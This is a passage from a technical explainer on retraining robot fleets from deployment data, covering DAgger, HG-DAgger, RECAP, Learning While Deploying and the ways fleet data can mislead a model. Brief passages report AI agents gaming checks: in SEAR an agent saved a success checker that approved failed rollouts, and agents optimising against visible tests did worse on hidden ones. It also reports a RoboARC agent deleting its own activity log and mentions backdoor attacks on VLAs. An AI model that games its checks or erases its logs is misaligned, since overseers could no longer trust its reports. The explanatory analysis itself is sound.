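The essay also cites Xiaomi, which took about four months to raise success on a nut-insertion task from 90.2% to 98%. That is slow, but failures fell by about four-fifths, so the example is weak evidence that the data were of little use. Another argument is that no fleet could cover every possible situation. Describing a two-armed mobile robot and ten objects takes 78 numbers, and trying ten values of each would require 10⁷⁸ combinations. A fleet doesn't need to cover them all, because most are useless and a policy can apply what it learns in one to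 similar ones.

The essay's exceptions are driving, where a single task is valuable enough to justify endless data, and homes, where something new happens all the time. But according to the essay, Tesla's huge store of driving recordings did not by itself produce a driverless taxi.

Scanford partly supports both sides. Its gains soon levelled off, as the sceptics would expect, but data from one library also helped the model read text elsewhere. Many tasks involve reading, so it may transfer better than a good grip on one kind of bag. The sceptics are probably right that hours of operation are a poor measure of the data's value. Deployment data are most clearly useful for fixing faults in the job the robot already does, as long as new faults keep appearing.

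To teach robots new abilities, the essay recommends using varied environments or having staff invent new tasks. Haddadin and colleagues plan a similar approach, with missions that get harder as the robots improve, but they have not yet measured how much robots learn from these missions.

### Recordings from homes and streets

The places that supply the most novel data also raise the most serious privacy problems. A parcel-handling arm mostly films parcels, but a home robot may film bedrooms, medicine packets and visitors who never agreed to it, and a driverless car films people on the pavement. European data-protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose.

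This conflicts with several of the methods above. Random sampling collects recordings of ordinary family life even when no fault has occurred to justify it. Early deletion can destroy evidence needed to investigate a later complaint. Blurring faces protects pedestrians' privacy, but it can hide whether someone was looking at the car before stepping into the road.

*Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion* (2026), a survey that briefly discusses vehicle fleets, mentions federated learning and differential privacy as ways to learn from customers' data without exposing it. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own recordings and sends back only changes to the model, so engineers can't watch a recording of a failure or check its label. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much anyone can learn about a single recording. The noise also makes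 it harder for the model to learn from rare events, which are often the ones the operator most wants it to learn from.

A home robot could report the outcome, software version and any intervention for every rollout, and ask the resident before uploading video of a failure. The operator would get a nearly complete count of failures with very little video. But the videos would come only from households that agreed, and their homes may not be typical.

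## Retraining on fleet data

Engineers usually use labelled recordings to retrain the robot's policy. The hard part is finding the right commands for the states in which the policy went wrong. A person can supply those commands, or the robots can learn from the outcomes of many attempts which of their own commands worked.

### Labelling the states the policy reaches

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, has an expert label the states that the policy reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

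1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right command in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy.

If the parcel arm tends to stop 1 cm short of a parcel, one round of DAgger pairs the camera image from that position with the command "1 cm forward" and adds the pair to the training data.

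An untrained policy can damage a robot, so the expert can share control in the early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that collects the data as

π(collect) = β π(expert) + (1 − β) π(learner)

where β is the expert's share of control. Engineers can start with β near 1 and lower it as the learner improves.

DAgger changes how fast errors can grow with the length of the task. For behaviour cloning, the worst-case extra loss grows with T², where T is the number of steps. For DAgger, let ε be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong command can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

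Now imagine a series of rollouts in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. With t = 0 the expert does the whole task, and with t = T the policy does. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single command. The change costs at most u, and it costs nothing unless the two disagree at that step. Adding up all T changes gives

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If ε is 0.1%, u is 10 and the task has 500 steps, the extra cost is at most 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles this limit to 10.

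The growth is linear only if u stays small, so the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If a dropped parcel falls behind the belt where nobody can reach it, one mistake can make the robot fail at every remaining step. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Each round of retraining produces a new policy, which reaches new states. DAgger therefore keeps the data from every earlier round. Its guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last one, so an engineer should test several of them.

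The method also needs an expert who can consistently give the right command in any state. In one of the original experiments, the expert was a near-optimal planning program for a Super Mario game, which could label as many states as necessary. A person labelling a 50-second arm rollout at ten commands a second would have to give 500 answers, which would take about 42 minutes at five seconds each. It is also hard to judge a 3 cm movement from a still image without seeing what happens next.

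### Learning from takeovers

In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it needs correcting. During a takeover, the person steers the arm in the usual way and sees the result of each command. The controller is trained to copy these commands.

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, an October 2026 study by Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, used this method to prepare policies for fleets of up to 96 robots. The team kept a chunk of commands only if a person had given every command in it. Each chunk covers 30 commands, or one second, so a four-second takeover in the middle of a rollout contains 91 usable overlapping chunks, while a half-second nudge contains none.

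The team also dropped the first few chunks of each takeover, because people may hesitate or jerk the controls as they take over. Another filter removed the examples with the largest training penalties from each batch. The team acknowledges that a large penalty doesn't prove the person was wrong. This filter could remove the corrections that differ most from what the policy already does, which may be the most useful.

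The moments just before a takeover need different treatment because they contain the mistake. If a person takes one second to notice a slipping gripper and react, the recording includes about 30 bad commands before the correction begins. A rescued rollout usually ends in success, so training on whole successful rollouts will teach the policy to repeat the mistake. The 96-robot team stored whole rollouts but never used the robot's own commands as training examples at this stage.

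Leaving out the moments before a person intervenes discards evidence of which commands lead to trouble. Reinforcement learning can use these moments, but it has to avoid crediting the robot's commands for the person's rescue. If the arm lets a parcel slip, a person saves it and the rollout earns a reward, a calculation that ignores the intervention will treat the slip as a step towards success.

In the 96-robot study, average success across five tasks rose from 36.3% after copying demonstrations to 81.0% after HG-DAgger, which trains on human takeovers. Both figures come from two robots that had collected none of the training data. But as the fleet grew, success levelled off on phone charging and phone packaging, and fell on stool assembly. The team suggests one reason may be that people could not watch and correct so many robots well. Training with a single robot sometimes made the policy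 worse, perhaps because it had adapted to one machine and one operator.

### RECAP

Physical Intelligence trained its model π∗0.6 with RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe in *π∗0.6* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations, the robot's own rollouts, and corrections from experts who take over.
2. Train a value function on the outcomes, so that it estimates from any state how well the rollout will turn out.
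3. Use the change in this estimate to label each action as better than usual or not.
4. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input.
5. Run the policy with the label set to "better", collect more rollouts and repeat.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, built their own version of RECAP for comparison and write the labelling step as

A(t) = r(t) + … + r(t+H−1) + V(t+H) − V(t)

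I(t) = 1 if A(t) > c or a person gave the command, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the reward, V the value estimate, H the number of commands in a chunk, and A the advantage. I is the label the policy receives, and c is a threshold.

Suppose the arm earns a reward only at the end of the task, and the threshold c is 0.1. A regrip that raises the value estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.2, so it gets the label 1. If the parcel then starts to slide and the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the advantage is −0.3 and the label is 0. The policy trains on both actions, but in operation it receives only the label 1, so it should produce actions like the regrip. Human corrections always get the label 1, even if their advantage is below c.

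The threshold controls how selective the policy becomes. Wang and colleagues set it so that 30% of the steps in their data counted as better. Earlier work used a threshold of zero and instead strengthened the label's effect while the robot was running. Amin and colleagues warn that making this effect very strong can push the policy towards extreme, aggressive motions.

Old data stay in use throughout. RECAP first pre-trains a general policy on recorded data with the same kind of labels, then specializes it in particular tasks. The company ran RECAP's trials itself. The trials used tasks that the policy had practised, so the gains in throughput and reliability are better evidence of improvement on familiar tasks than of an ability to handle new ones.

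Fleet data can also help when it is simply added to pre-training. Physical Intelligence added recordings from its partner Weave's laundry robots to a model's pre-training data, then fine-tuned the model as usual. Compared with the same model trained without these recordings, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. These are the developer's own figures, but they measure something a customer would notice.

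### Training while the robots work

RECAP alternates between collecting data and retraining, so robots may repeat a known mistake for a whole round before they get a new policy. In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) connected a fleet to a central training computer so that collection and retraining could happen at the same time. The robots send in their rollouts and corrections, and the computer keeps sending back updated versions of one shared policy. SOP relies on a separate learning method to update the policy, and the team ran it with both HG-DAgger and RECAP on cloth folding, box assembly and grocery restocking.

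The policy took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success with one robot and about 72 minutes with four. *SOP* describes this improvement as near-linear in the number of robots, which seems generous, since four robots cut the time by a factor of 2.4, not 4. They also used more robot time in total, about 288 robot-minutes instead of 174, though an operator who needs a fix quickly might accept that. The developers measured learning speed on their own fleet, and the abstract contains no claims about other robots or sites.

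### Learning While Deploying

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at AgiBot, built on SOP with a different form of reinforcement learning. They used 16 two-armed robots to train a single policy for eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other four took three to five minutes: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings from before the trial. These consisted of 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of rollouts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately steered the robots into failures. The team first trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then used all the recordings for reinforcement learning before the robots started work.

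During the trial, the robots ran the policy and a person took over when necessary. The system stored the person's actions the same way as the robots'. A rollout received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

A single reward at the end says little about what happened minutes earlier. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account, gives the example of a tea-making failure that began with a poor grasp much earlier. To trace outcomes back to their causes, the method trains two networks. The critic, Q, scores a chunk of commands in a given state. The value model, V, learns the range of scores that the critic gives to the chunks recorded in similar states. The critic's target for each chunk is

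target = reward + γ^H × (the τ-quantile of V in the next state)

The discount factor γ is 0.9999 per command, so success is worth more the sooner it comes. A chunk has H = 30 commands, or one second of motion, so success four minutes away is 7,200 commands ahead and is worth 0.9999^7200, or about 0.49, now.

The quantile τ sets how optimistic the target is. Suppose robots have tried five chunks in similar states, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.46, which makes the state look mediocre even though two of the chunks worked well. With τ = 0.8, the target uses 0.8. This value is never higher than the best recorded score, which matters because the critic's scores for untried commands may be badly wrong. The method also lowers τ when the value model's estimates are uncertain.

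The policy then changes in the direction of higher scores, but stays near a fixed reference, the policy that copied the demonstrations:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(Q ÷ λ)

Wang and colleagues set λ to 2. If the reference gives two chunks the same probability and the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.5, the formula changes the split between them from 50/50 to 55/45. This shift is small for a single choice of chunk, but a four-minute task contains 240 chunks.

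Their policy turns random numbers into commands over several passes, so this formula is hard to apply directly. The team instead calculates which small change to the finished commands would raise the critic's score, and converts that change into a correction for each pass.

Half of each training batch comes from the old recordings and half from the new ones. By the end of a four-hour trial, the fleet had collected about 60 hours of new data, so each hour of new data had roughly 11 times the influence of an hour of old data. During the trial, the team trained only the part of the policy that produces motion and left the part that interprets images and language unchanged. In a longer run of the system, a typical rollout was available for training 41 seconds after it ended, and a new policy reached the robots in 38 seconds.

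With the old recordings, Wang and colleagues set the targets for long tasks by looking ten chunks ahead, so that a success would affect the targets for earlier actions sooner. With live data, looking one chunk ahead worked better, so they made that change during the trial. They suspect that the longer targets spanned both the robot's actions and a person's, and so credited the robot's mistakes with the person's rescue.

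| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, old recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with live data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 that the paper calls an average success rate is a success rate only for the grocery half. On the long tasks, people scored each step as 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure, then averaged the scores. A robot that succeeded at each of six independent steps 91% of the time would complete all six only 57% of the time.

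The comparison with RECAP also isn't quite equal. Learning While Deploying trained on the earlier rollouts and the deliberate failures, while the team's version of RECAP trained on the demonstrations and about 120 hours of new rollouts. Some of the advantage may come from the extra recordings. The gain from 0.88 to 0.95 is better evidence that live data helps, because both versions started from the same recordings.

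Wang and colleagues varied the objects, clutter and shelf layouts in the grocery tests. They don't report how many trials they ran or mention testing on robots that weren't used in training. They acknowledge that the method has no explicit model of safety, so a dangerous shortcut that ends in success would receive the full reward.

### Ninety-six robots without new demonstrations

HG-DAgger and Learning While Deploying both had people ready to take over. After preparing its policies with HG-DAgger, the team with 96 robots tried to continue training them without new demonstrations or corrections. People only reset the scene and recorded whether each rollout succeeded.

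The team's method doesn't use a value function. The policy copies the robots' own successful rollouts, and failures determine which parts it practises most:

1. When a rollout fails, the system takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. It searches the fleet's recent successes for moments with similar camera images and joint positions.
3. It picks the ten closest matches, and adds a second of motion before and after each.
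4. It raises the priority of those passages, so that the policy trains on them more often.

For each chunk of commands, the new priority is

w(new) = 0.88 × w(old) + (share of the chunk that lies inside a matching passage)

Suppose two chunks both start with a priority of 1. If ten failures in a row match the first chunk and none match the second, the chunks' priorities become about 6.3 and 0.28. The policy then trains on the first chunk about 23 times as often. So if one robot keeps failing to close the lid of a phone box, the policy trains more often on successful closings from the whole fleet.

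The team tested each policy 120 times, split between two robots of the same model that had collected no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

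These rates count only complete successes, judged by written rules, so they are easier to interpret than the step scores from Learning While Deploying. On average, the policies' success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of six people steering the same robots. The people succeeded only 75% of the time on phone packaging. A policy that copies corrections from people like these may not do much better, which could be another reason HG-DAgger levelled off.

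Training a policy to copy successes can make it worse. Phone packaging started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with 16 robots. When the team stopped matching successes to failures and trained the policy on all successes equally, it fell to 64.2%. Training with only eight robots also made phone packaging and stool assembly worse than before. The team thinks small fleets may not record enough kinds of success to match their failures.

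Performance also depended on several settings, including how often the robots received updates. The 16-robot policy scored 86.7% with an update every 500 training steps, 75% with one every 100, and 80% with one every 1,500. An operator using the method on different robots would probably have to find new settings.

The study doesn't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied six times as much experience as 16. A smaller fleet that ran for longer might have done as well. All the training robots worked at a single site, each policy did only one task, and the clothes-folding test used shirts in the same three colours as the training. The tests on held-out robots show that the skill transfers between machines of one model, but not that it transfers to new objects or buildings.

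The method requires less expert steering, but people still have to judge each rollout and reset the table. In one working day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 rollouts, or about 24 a minute. Faults interrupted 22 of the robots that day, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time because the others kept working.

The 96-robot team also compared its method with RECAP. On phone packaging, its version of RECAP scored 75%, slightly below the starting policy, but the team ran only one round of improvement, and RECAP's designers intended several. In each of these studies, developers also tested their own method, and a method can do much better when its inventors run it than when a rival does. Nobody has yet compared RECAP, Learning While Deploying and the 96-robot method on the same tasks and data, with an outside team scoring the results.

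### When a narrower repair is better

Besides retraining, an engineer can correct a fault by adding a rule, changing a map or narrowing the operational design domain.

If one parcel in 200 is a torn envelope and the parcel arms drop 40% of them, a fleet that processes 50,000 parcels a day handles 250 torn envelopes and drops 100.

A rule could send every torn envelope to a person. If the camera system recognises 90% of tears, people handle 225 envelopes a day and the arms drop 10 of the remaining 25. If the system also misclassifies 1% of ordinary parcels as torn, people get another 498 parcels a day. Handling all 723 items at 20 seconds each takes about four hours.

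Retraining might cut the drop rate for torn envelopes from 40% to 10%, which prevents 75 drops a day without any extra handling. But it also changes the policy's behaviour on the other 49,750 parcels, and a policy can lose old skills as it learns new ones. If the failure rate on those parcels rises by only 0.15 percentage points, about 75 new failures a day cancel the benefit. A few hundred test rollouts would be unlikely to reveal such a small change.

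A rule affects only the parcels that trigger it, so engineers can predict its effects much more easily than those of retraining. However, somebody has to describe the fault in advance and build a reliable detector for it. That works for torn envelopes, but it is hard to write a rule for every way a soft bag can slip. Rules can also conflict, and a set of 20 has 190 pairs to check.

| Repair | Suits | Main weakness |
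|---|---|---|
| Smaller operating domain | Serious faults in conditions the operator can recognise | Lost service, and no new data from those conditions |
| Map change | Faults tied to a known place | Becomes wrong when the place changes |
| Rule | Faults that are easy to describe and detect | Conflicts with other rules, and misses variations |
| Retraining | Faults that take many forms | May change behaviour elsewhere |

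Operators often start with the fix they can make fastest. On the day one of its cars entered a flooded road, Waymo restricted where and when its fleet drove, long before it could have collected enough flood recordings for retraining. The policy may also not be the cause of a failure, so it helps to check before retraining. The Siemens packing team traced many of its failures to badly placed cameras, and moving a camera takes less work than collecting 60 hours of data.

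A temporary limit on where a fleet drives can easily become permanent. A fleet that avoids flooded roads records no data on them, so the operator has nothing to retrain on and no evidence that lifting the limit would be safe. To lift it, the operator has to collect the missing data another way, such as with a person at the wheel, on a closed track or in simulation.

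## How learning from its own fleet can mislead a model

A fleet's recordings are a biased sample of the world because they depend on where the operator lets the robots work, which situations the current policy gets into, and which moments the recording triggers save. A gap or error in the recordings can affect how the retrained policy behaves, and that policy then collects the next batch. A small fault can therefore persist through many rounds of retraining, or grow.

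### Missing conditions and missing failures

Suppose 2,000 of a car operator's first 100,000 recordings show wet roads. The operator then restricts the fleet to dry roads and adds 100,000 recordings in each of the next three rounds. The wet share falls from 2% to 0.5%, so if a model's training data is sampled uniformly from all the recordings, wet roads appear in it a quarter as often.

Restricting the cars to dry weather also raises the fleet's success rate, even though the model hasn't changed. If the cars complete 99% of dry trips and 80% of wet trips without trouble, and one trip in ten is wet, the overall rate is 97.1%. Without the wet trips, it is 99%. A jump in the success rate straight after a restriction is therefore a warning sign, and the operator can avoid being misled by reporting each condition separately.

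The remedy is to collect the missing data deliberately. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from their own experience. One system it covers, F4R, rebuilds each diagnosed failure as a simulated scene and practises there. On four physical tasks under unfamiliar conditions, F4R did 18.75 percentage points better than targeted imitation learning with the same budget. But it can only rebuild failures that have already happened, and a fleet that never drives on wet roads won't record any wet-road failures.

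Failures that don't set off a trigger leave a similar gap. In the parcel fleet, the monitor flagged 400 of the 500 daily failures and missed 100. Suppose each round of retraining halves the number of flagged failures but doesn't change the number of unflagged ones. After three rounds, the fleet has 50 flagged failures a day and still has 100 unflagged ones. Flagged failures have fallen by 88%, but total failures have fallen by only 70%, and two-thirds of the remaining failures are ones no engineer has seen. A sign of this problem is that alarms become rarer while complaints continue at the old rate.

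A random sample of unflagged rollouts would reveal the problem. Random sampling is useful for estimating how often a model fails, but targeted data can work much better for teaching it. RoboCoach, another system in the review by Luo and colleagues, used a world model to choose where people should give demonstrations. On a Franka arm, this raised success from 13.3% to 75%, compared with 30% when the same number of demonstrations was spread evenly across the tasks.

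Keeping only a policy's own successes also narrows the data, because they mostly show what it can already do. *CoachSI* (2026) compared such successes with rollouts coached by a vision-language model, which gave the robot each next instruction. On 18 long tasks in new scenes, the policy succeeded 47.4% of the time before retraining, about 52% after training on its own successes, and 59.3% after training on the same amount of data from the coached rollouts. Luo and colleagues also cite a study that collected data for more than 100 hours, in which gains from autonomous data levelled off and sometimes reversed.

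*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a policy trained on selected rollouts came within three percentage points of one trained on expert demonstrations. This seems to be evidence that such data doesn't mislead a model, but an AI agent had directed the robot during those rollouts, so they may have included successes that the policy couldn't have managed alone.

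### Learning from wrong success labels

If a detector labels a failed rollout as a success, the next policy may copy the failure. The error then fades or grows depending on which failures the detector mislabels.

In an example with invented numbers, a parcel arm makes 1,000 attempts in each round. In the first round, 700 parcels reach the scanner and 300 land just short of it. The success detector accepts all the real successes and 10% of the short drops. Engineers train the next policy only on the accepted attempts from the latest round, and that policy reproduces successes and short drops in the same proportions as its training data.

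If the detector randomly passes one in ten short drops, the first training set contains 30 short drops among 730 rollouts, or 4.1%. The next policy then makes that mistake 4.1% of the time, and the detector again removes nine-tenths of those cases. Repeating this soon almost eliminates the error.

But the 30 may have something in common, such as a gripper that blocks the camera's view of the gap. The detector would then pass every drop of this kind, so the 4.1% would never decrease.

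The share of hidden drops, which are recorded as successes, can also rise in the training data because letting go early saves time and some training methods favour quick or smooth successes. If each hidden drop counts three times as much as a real success, their share grows every round.

| Training data after | Random 10% pass | One hidden kind always passes | Hidden kind also counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
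| Round 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 11% |
| Round 2 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 28% |
| Round 3 | 0.04% | 4.1% | 54% |

In the last column, the arm's true success rate is 70% in the first round, 89% in the second and 72% in the third, and the next policy would succeed only 46% of the time. The detector's estimate is 73% at first and 100% every time after that. The later decline is easy to miss because the initial improvement is real.

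Real detectors probably resemble the second and third cases more than the first. A detector with the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues found in one model would repeatedly miss the same ambiguous failures.

In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents practised simulated robot tasks and saved useful programs for later. In one run, the agent saved a success checker, and 91% of the 699 later rollouts it approved had actually failed. The run ended with 4.6% success, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The mistake spread through saved code instead of retraining, so this is only indirect evidence about learned policies.

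Training in a learned simulator, or world model, can also produce false progress. In PlayWorld, a system that Luo and colleagues discuss, long training kept increasing the predicted reward while success on the physical robot fell, because the policy had adapted to small errors in the world model's predictions.

The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted rollouts using evidence that the detector lacks, such as a second camera or a weight sensor under the scanner. If 4.1% of accepted rollouts contain hidden drops, checking 100 of them has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. A person watching the same blocked camera view might find none. In RoboCat, an earlier self-improving robot system, a learned model labelled successes for training, but people counted the outcomes in the final tests.

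### What a rescue conceals

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording doesn't show how the rollout would have ended. Suppose people intervene in 100 rollouts, and the robot would have recovered by itself in 60 of them. Counting all 100 as failures understates the policy's success rate, and counting them all as successes overstates it. The training data also lacks the 60 recoveries and 40 failures that would have happened without intervention.

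Early human help can make a policy appear more capable than it is. If people later help less, the policy may reach states for which it has little data. A wide gap between assisted and unassisted success rates, as in the Sirius-Fleet simulations, is a sign of this problem.

When the worst result is a dropped parcel, helpers can let the robot finish its attempt in a random tenth of the cases where they would normally intervene. Each of those outcomes then counts as about ten rollouts in the failure count. Letting the attempt finish would be indefensible for a car approaching a pedestrian, so engineers have to use simulation instead.

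Training on completed failures also helps models judge outcomes. Luo and colleagues cite a test on a physical arm in which a world model fine-tuned only on successes rated 90% of unseen failing sequences as resembling successes. After further training on failures confirmed by running them, the model rated only 33% that way.

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trains the policy only on approved repairs. An operator who uses this method should therefore store the policy's own mistakes separately for training judge models.

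### New skills displacing old ones

Retraining a policy on recent problems can make it worse at tasks it used to do well. For example, a policy might have one adjustable number, the force of its grip. Boxes need 10 newtons and soft bags need 4. After training on boxes, the policy grips with 10 newtons. If engineers then train it only on bags, the force falls towards 4 newtons and the boxes slip.

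A real policy can learn to use the camera image to apply a different force to each object. But if the new training data contain no boxes, the training penalty does nothing to preserve the force that boxes need.

An old skill can also break when the meaning of the policy's output changes. Policies often output numbers in a fixed range, which software converts into distances. If new recordings contain longer reaches and engineers rescale the output so that 1 means 20 cm instead of 10 cm, an old output of 0.5 moves the arm 10 cm instead of 5 cm. FAN, a method in the review by Luo and colleagues, prevents this by keeping the scale fixed.

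The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep old examples in the training data. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew half of their training examples from the original demonstrations, much as Wang and colleagues mixed old and new recordings in *Learning while Deploying*. Qi and colleagues didn't compare this mix with training on new data alone, so their gains don't show how much the old data contributed.

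Luo and colleagues review more encouraging evidence from simulated tests on LIBERO. Large pretrained VLAs forgot far less than small policies trained from scratch, and replaying old examples sometimes removed the forgetting altogether. Skills that seemed lost also came back quickly with more training, but an operator still has to notice the loss before customers do.

Retesting a model on a fixed set of old tasks can reveal whether new training has made it worse at them. When a system called Q-DEG trained a VLA on difficult simulated scenes, its success rate in unseen difficult scenes rose from 67.2% to 80.9%, but its performance on ordinary scenes fell slightly. Tests on only the difficult scenes would have missed that drop. *RoboEvo²* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which keeps a change to a saved robot skill only if the tasks that previously succeeded using that skill still succeed.

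A fixed test set becomes less trustworthy the more often engineers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true success rate of 90%, and engineers try each one 100 times. The best will score about 95% on average, purely by luck. This is a general statistical result, but Luo and colleagues report a related problem in simulated robot work. AI agents that improved policies against visible tests lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the researchers added hidden disturbances. Engineers therefore need some tests they don't use to choose models.

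### Monitors fitted to the old policy

Retraining a policy can make its failure monitor outdated, even if the policy improves. A probe like SAFE's reads the policy's internal features, and retraining may change what those features mean. The types of failure can also change. For example, once an arm learns to take a jar out of a cupboard reliably, it may start to fail at opening the jar, a step it rarely reached before.

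Qi and colleagues measured the second effect in simulation. An AI agent wrote programs that recognised common kinds of failure from the recorded positions of the robot and objects. On three benchmarks, these programs correctly classified 94% to 97% of the old policy's failed rollouts, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's. After the agent revised the programs, their accuracy on the retrained policy's failures rose to between 93% and 96%.

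These programs analysed finished rollouts and didn't use the policy's internal features. A live probe might lose more accuracy because the features would change as well as the failures. On a working fleet, this loss would show up as an alarm rate that changes sharply with a release while random checks find about as many failures as before.

To recalibrate a monitor, engineers run the new policy, confirm which rollouts succeed and set the threshold again. They need to confirm the successes because mislabelled failures can raise the threshold. If the five highest peaks in the earlier example with 99 calibration rollouts came from failures mislabelled as successes, the threshold would equal the lowest of those five peaks, and the monitor would miss many similar failures.

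Recalibrating the threshold won't help if the monitor can no longer tell success from failure, so engineers may have to retrain the monitor too. Luo and colleagues report some evidence from physical robots for updating learned judges, although these judges supplied training rewards, not live alarms. On two Franka tasks, RLER refitted its judge to rollouts from the current policy. Over two rounds, success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on the other, 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with an unchanged judge.

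Retraining a judge only on examples it selected can preserve its old blind spots, and retraining it only on recent failures can leave it unable to recognise earlier ones. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of independently checked examples that covers both the blind spots and the earlier failures.

### One model, many identical mistakes

Robots with the same model, sensors and software tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. If a reflection makes one car misread a lane, the next car may misread it too. Seven Waymo cars entering one work zone would fit this pattern. People make different mistakes in the same place because their habits and experience differ.

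The average failure rate doesn't show this risk. Suppose 100 parcel arms each have a 1% chance of needing help in any hour. If their failures are independent, about one arm needs help in a typical hour, and ten helpers would almost always be enough. But if a new kind of bag reaches every site at the same time and stops all 100 arms in one hour out of every 100, the average is still 1%, and ten helpers would be far too few in that hour.

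Correlation also makes a large fleet's results less informative than they look. Luo and colleagues warn that trials with the same scenes or model versions are less independent than the usual calculation assumes. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

N ÷ [ 1 + (N − 1)ρ ]

where N is the number of trials and ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. With one trial on each of 100 robots and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 9. A hundred successes may therefore be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

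Sharing a model also lets updates spread across the whole fleet in under a minute, as in *Learning while Deploying*. This helps when an update fixes a fault, but a harmful update would spread just as fast.

Operators can look for the problem by grouping failures by place, time, object and software version. After the first failure at a junction, they can close it to the rest of the fleet while they investigate. A fallback with separate sensors and a simpler controller also helps, because it is less likely to repeat the shared model's mistake.

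### Corrupted recordings

Someone may also deliberately alter recordings or labels to teach a model the wrong behaviour. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a chosen cue appears, then does what the attacker trained it to do. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers and language models, and more recently on VLAs. Ordinary tests offer little protection because they are unlikely to include the cue.

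Fleet learning can increase the influence of a small amount of bad data. If one robot in 100 sends corrupted recordings and engineers sample evenly, those recordings make up 1% of the training examples. If a priority rule selects them 23 times as often as the rest, as can happen in the 96-robot method, their share rises to 19%. An operator can limit the damage by capping the share of a training batch that comes from one robot or site.

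The first defence is to record where data came from. *RoboEvo²* stores the starting state, instruction and policy version with each training record. If one version or site later proves untrustworthy, engineers can find its recordings, remove them and retrain. But knowing a recording's origin doesn't show that its contents are genuine, since a compromised robot can attach the correct origin to false data.

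Keeping a separate copy of a log makes it possible to detect when the original has been deleted or rewritten. *RoboARC* (2026), a simulated test of AI agents that write robot programs, used a monitor outside each agent's workspace to copy the agent's activity log. In 90 runs, the agent deleted the original log while tidying its files, so a missing log doesn't prove an attack.

Screening can remove some bad examples before training. Luo and colleagues cite Demo-SCORE, which used a robot's own rollouts to identify demonstrations that resembled failures. Removing them raised success on physical tasks by about 30 percentage points on average. CUPID used 25 rollouts to help choose which demonstrations to keep, which raised success on one Franka task from 44% to 84%.

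Both results concern poor demonstrations, whereas an attacker would try to make corrupted ones look good. A strict screen may also discard unusual but valid recordings, such as a rare recovery that the fleet needs. Engineers should therefore have a person review a random sample of both the recordings the screen rejects and those it accepts.

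## Testing a new model on physical robots before release

Screening can miss bad recordings, and retraining can damage skills it was not meant to change, so an operator should treat a retrained model as unproven and compare it with the model already in service. Simulated trials can rule out some bad candidates without using physical robots, but simulated parcels and grippers only approximate real ones.

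### Rules for a fair comparison

Suppose an engineer tests the old parcel-arm model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, sets out the parcels herself and judges each result. The new model succeeds more often. It may be better, but the afternoon light may also suit the cameras, or she may have set the parcels down more neatly for the model she spent weeks training. A few rules guard against such explanations:

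1. Before the first trial, write down what counts as success, the time limit and the number of trials.
2. Run both models from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next one.
3. Choose at random which model goes first each time.
4. Don't tell the people who set out the parcels and score the results which model is running.
5. Report every trial.

An engineer can easily break the last rule in good faith. If the new model fails 12 of 100 trials and the engineer discards five of the failures because a camera lagged, its success rate rises from 88% to 93%. The camera may have lagged in some successful trials too, but nobody had a reason to check. Engineers can still exclude faulty trials if they set the exclusion criteria in advance and apply them to successes and failures alike.

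### The Toyota study

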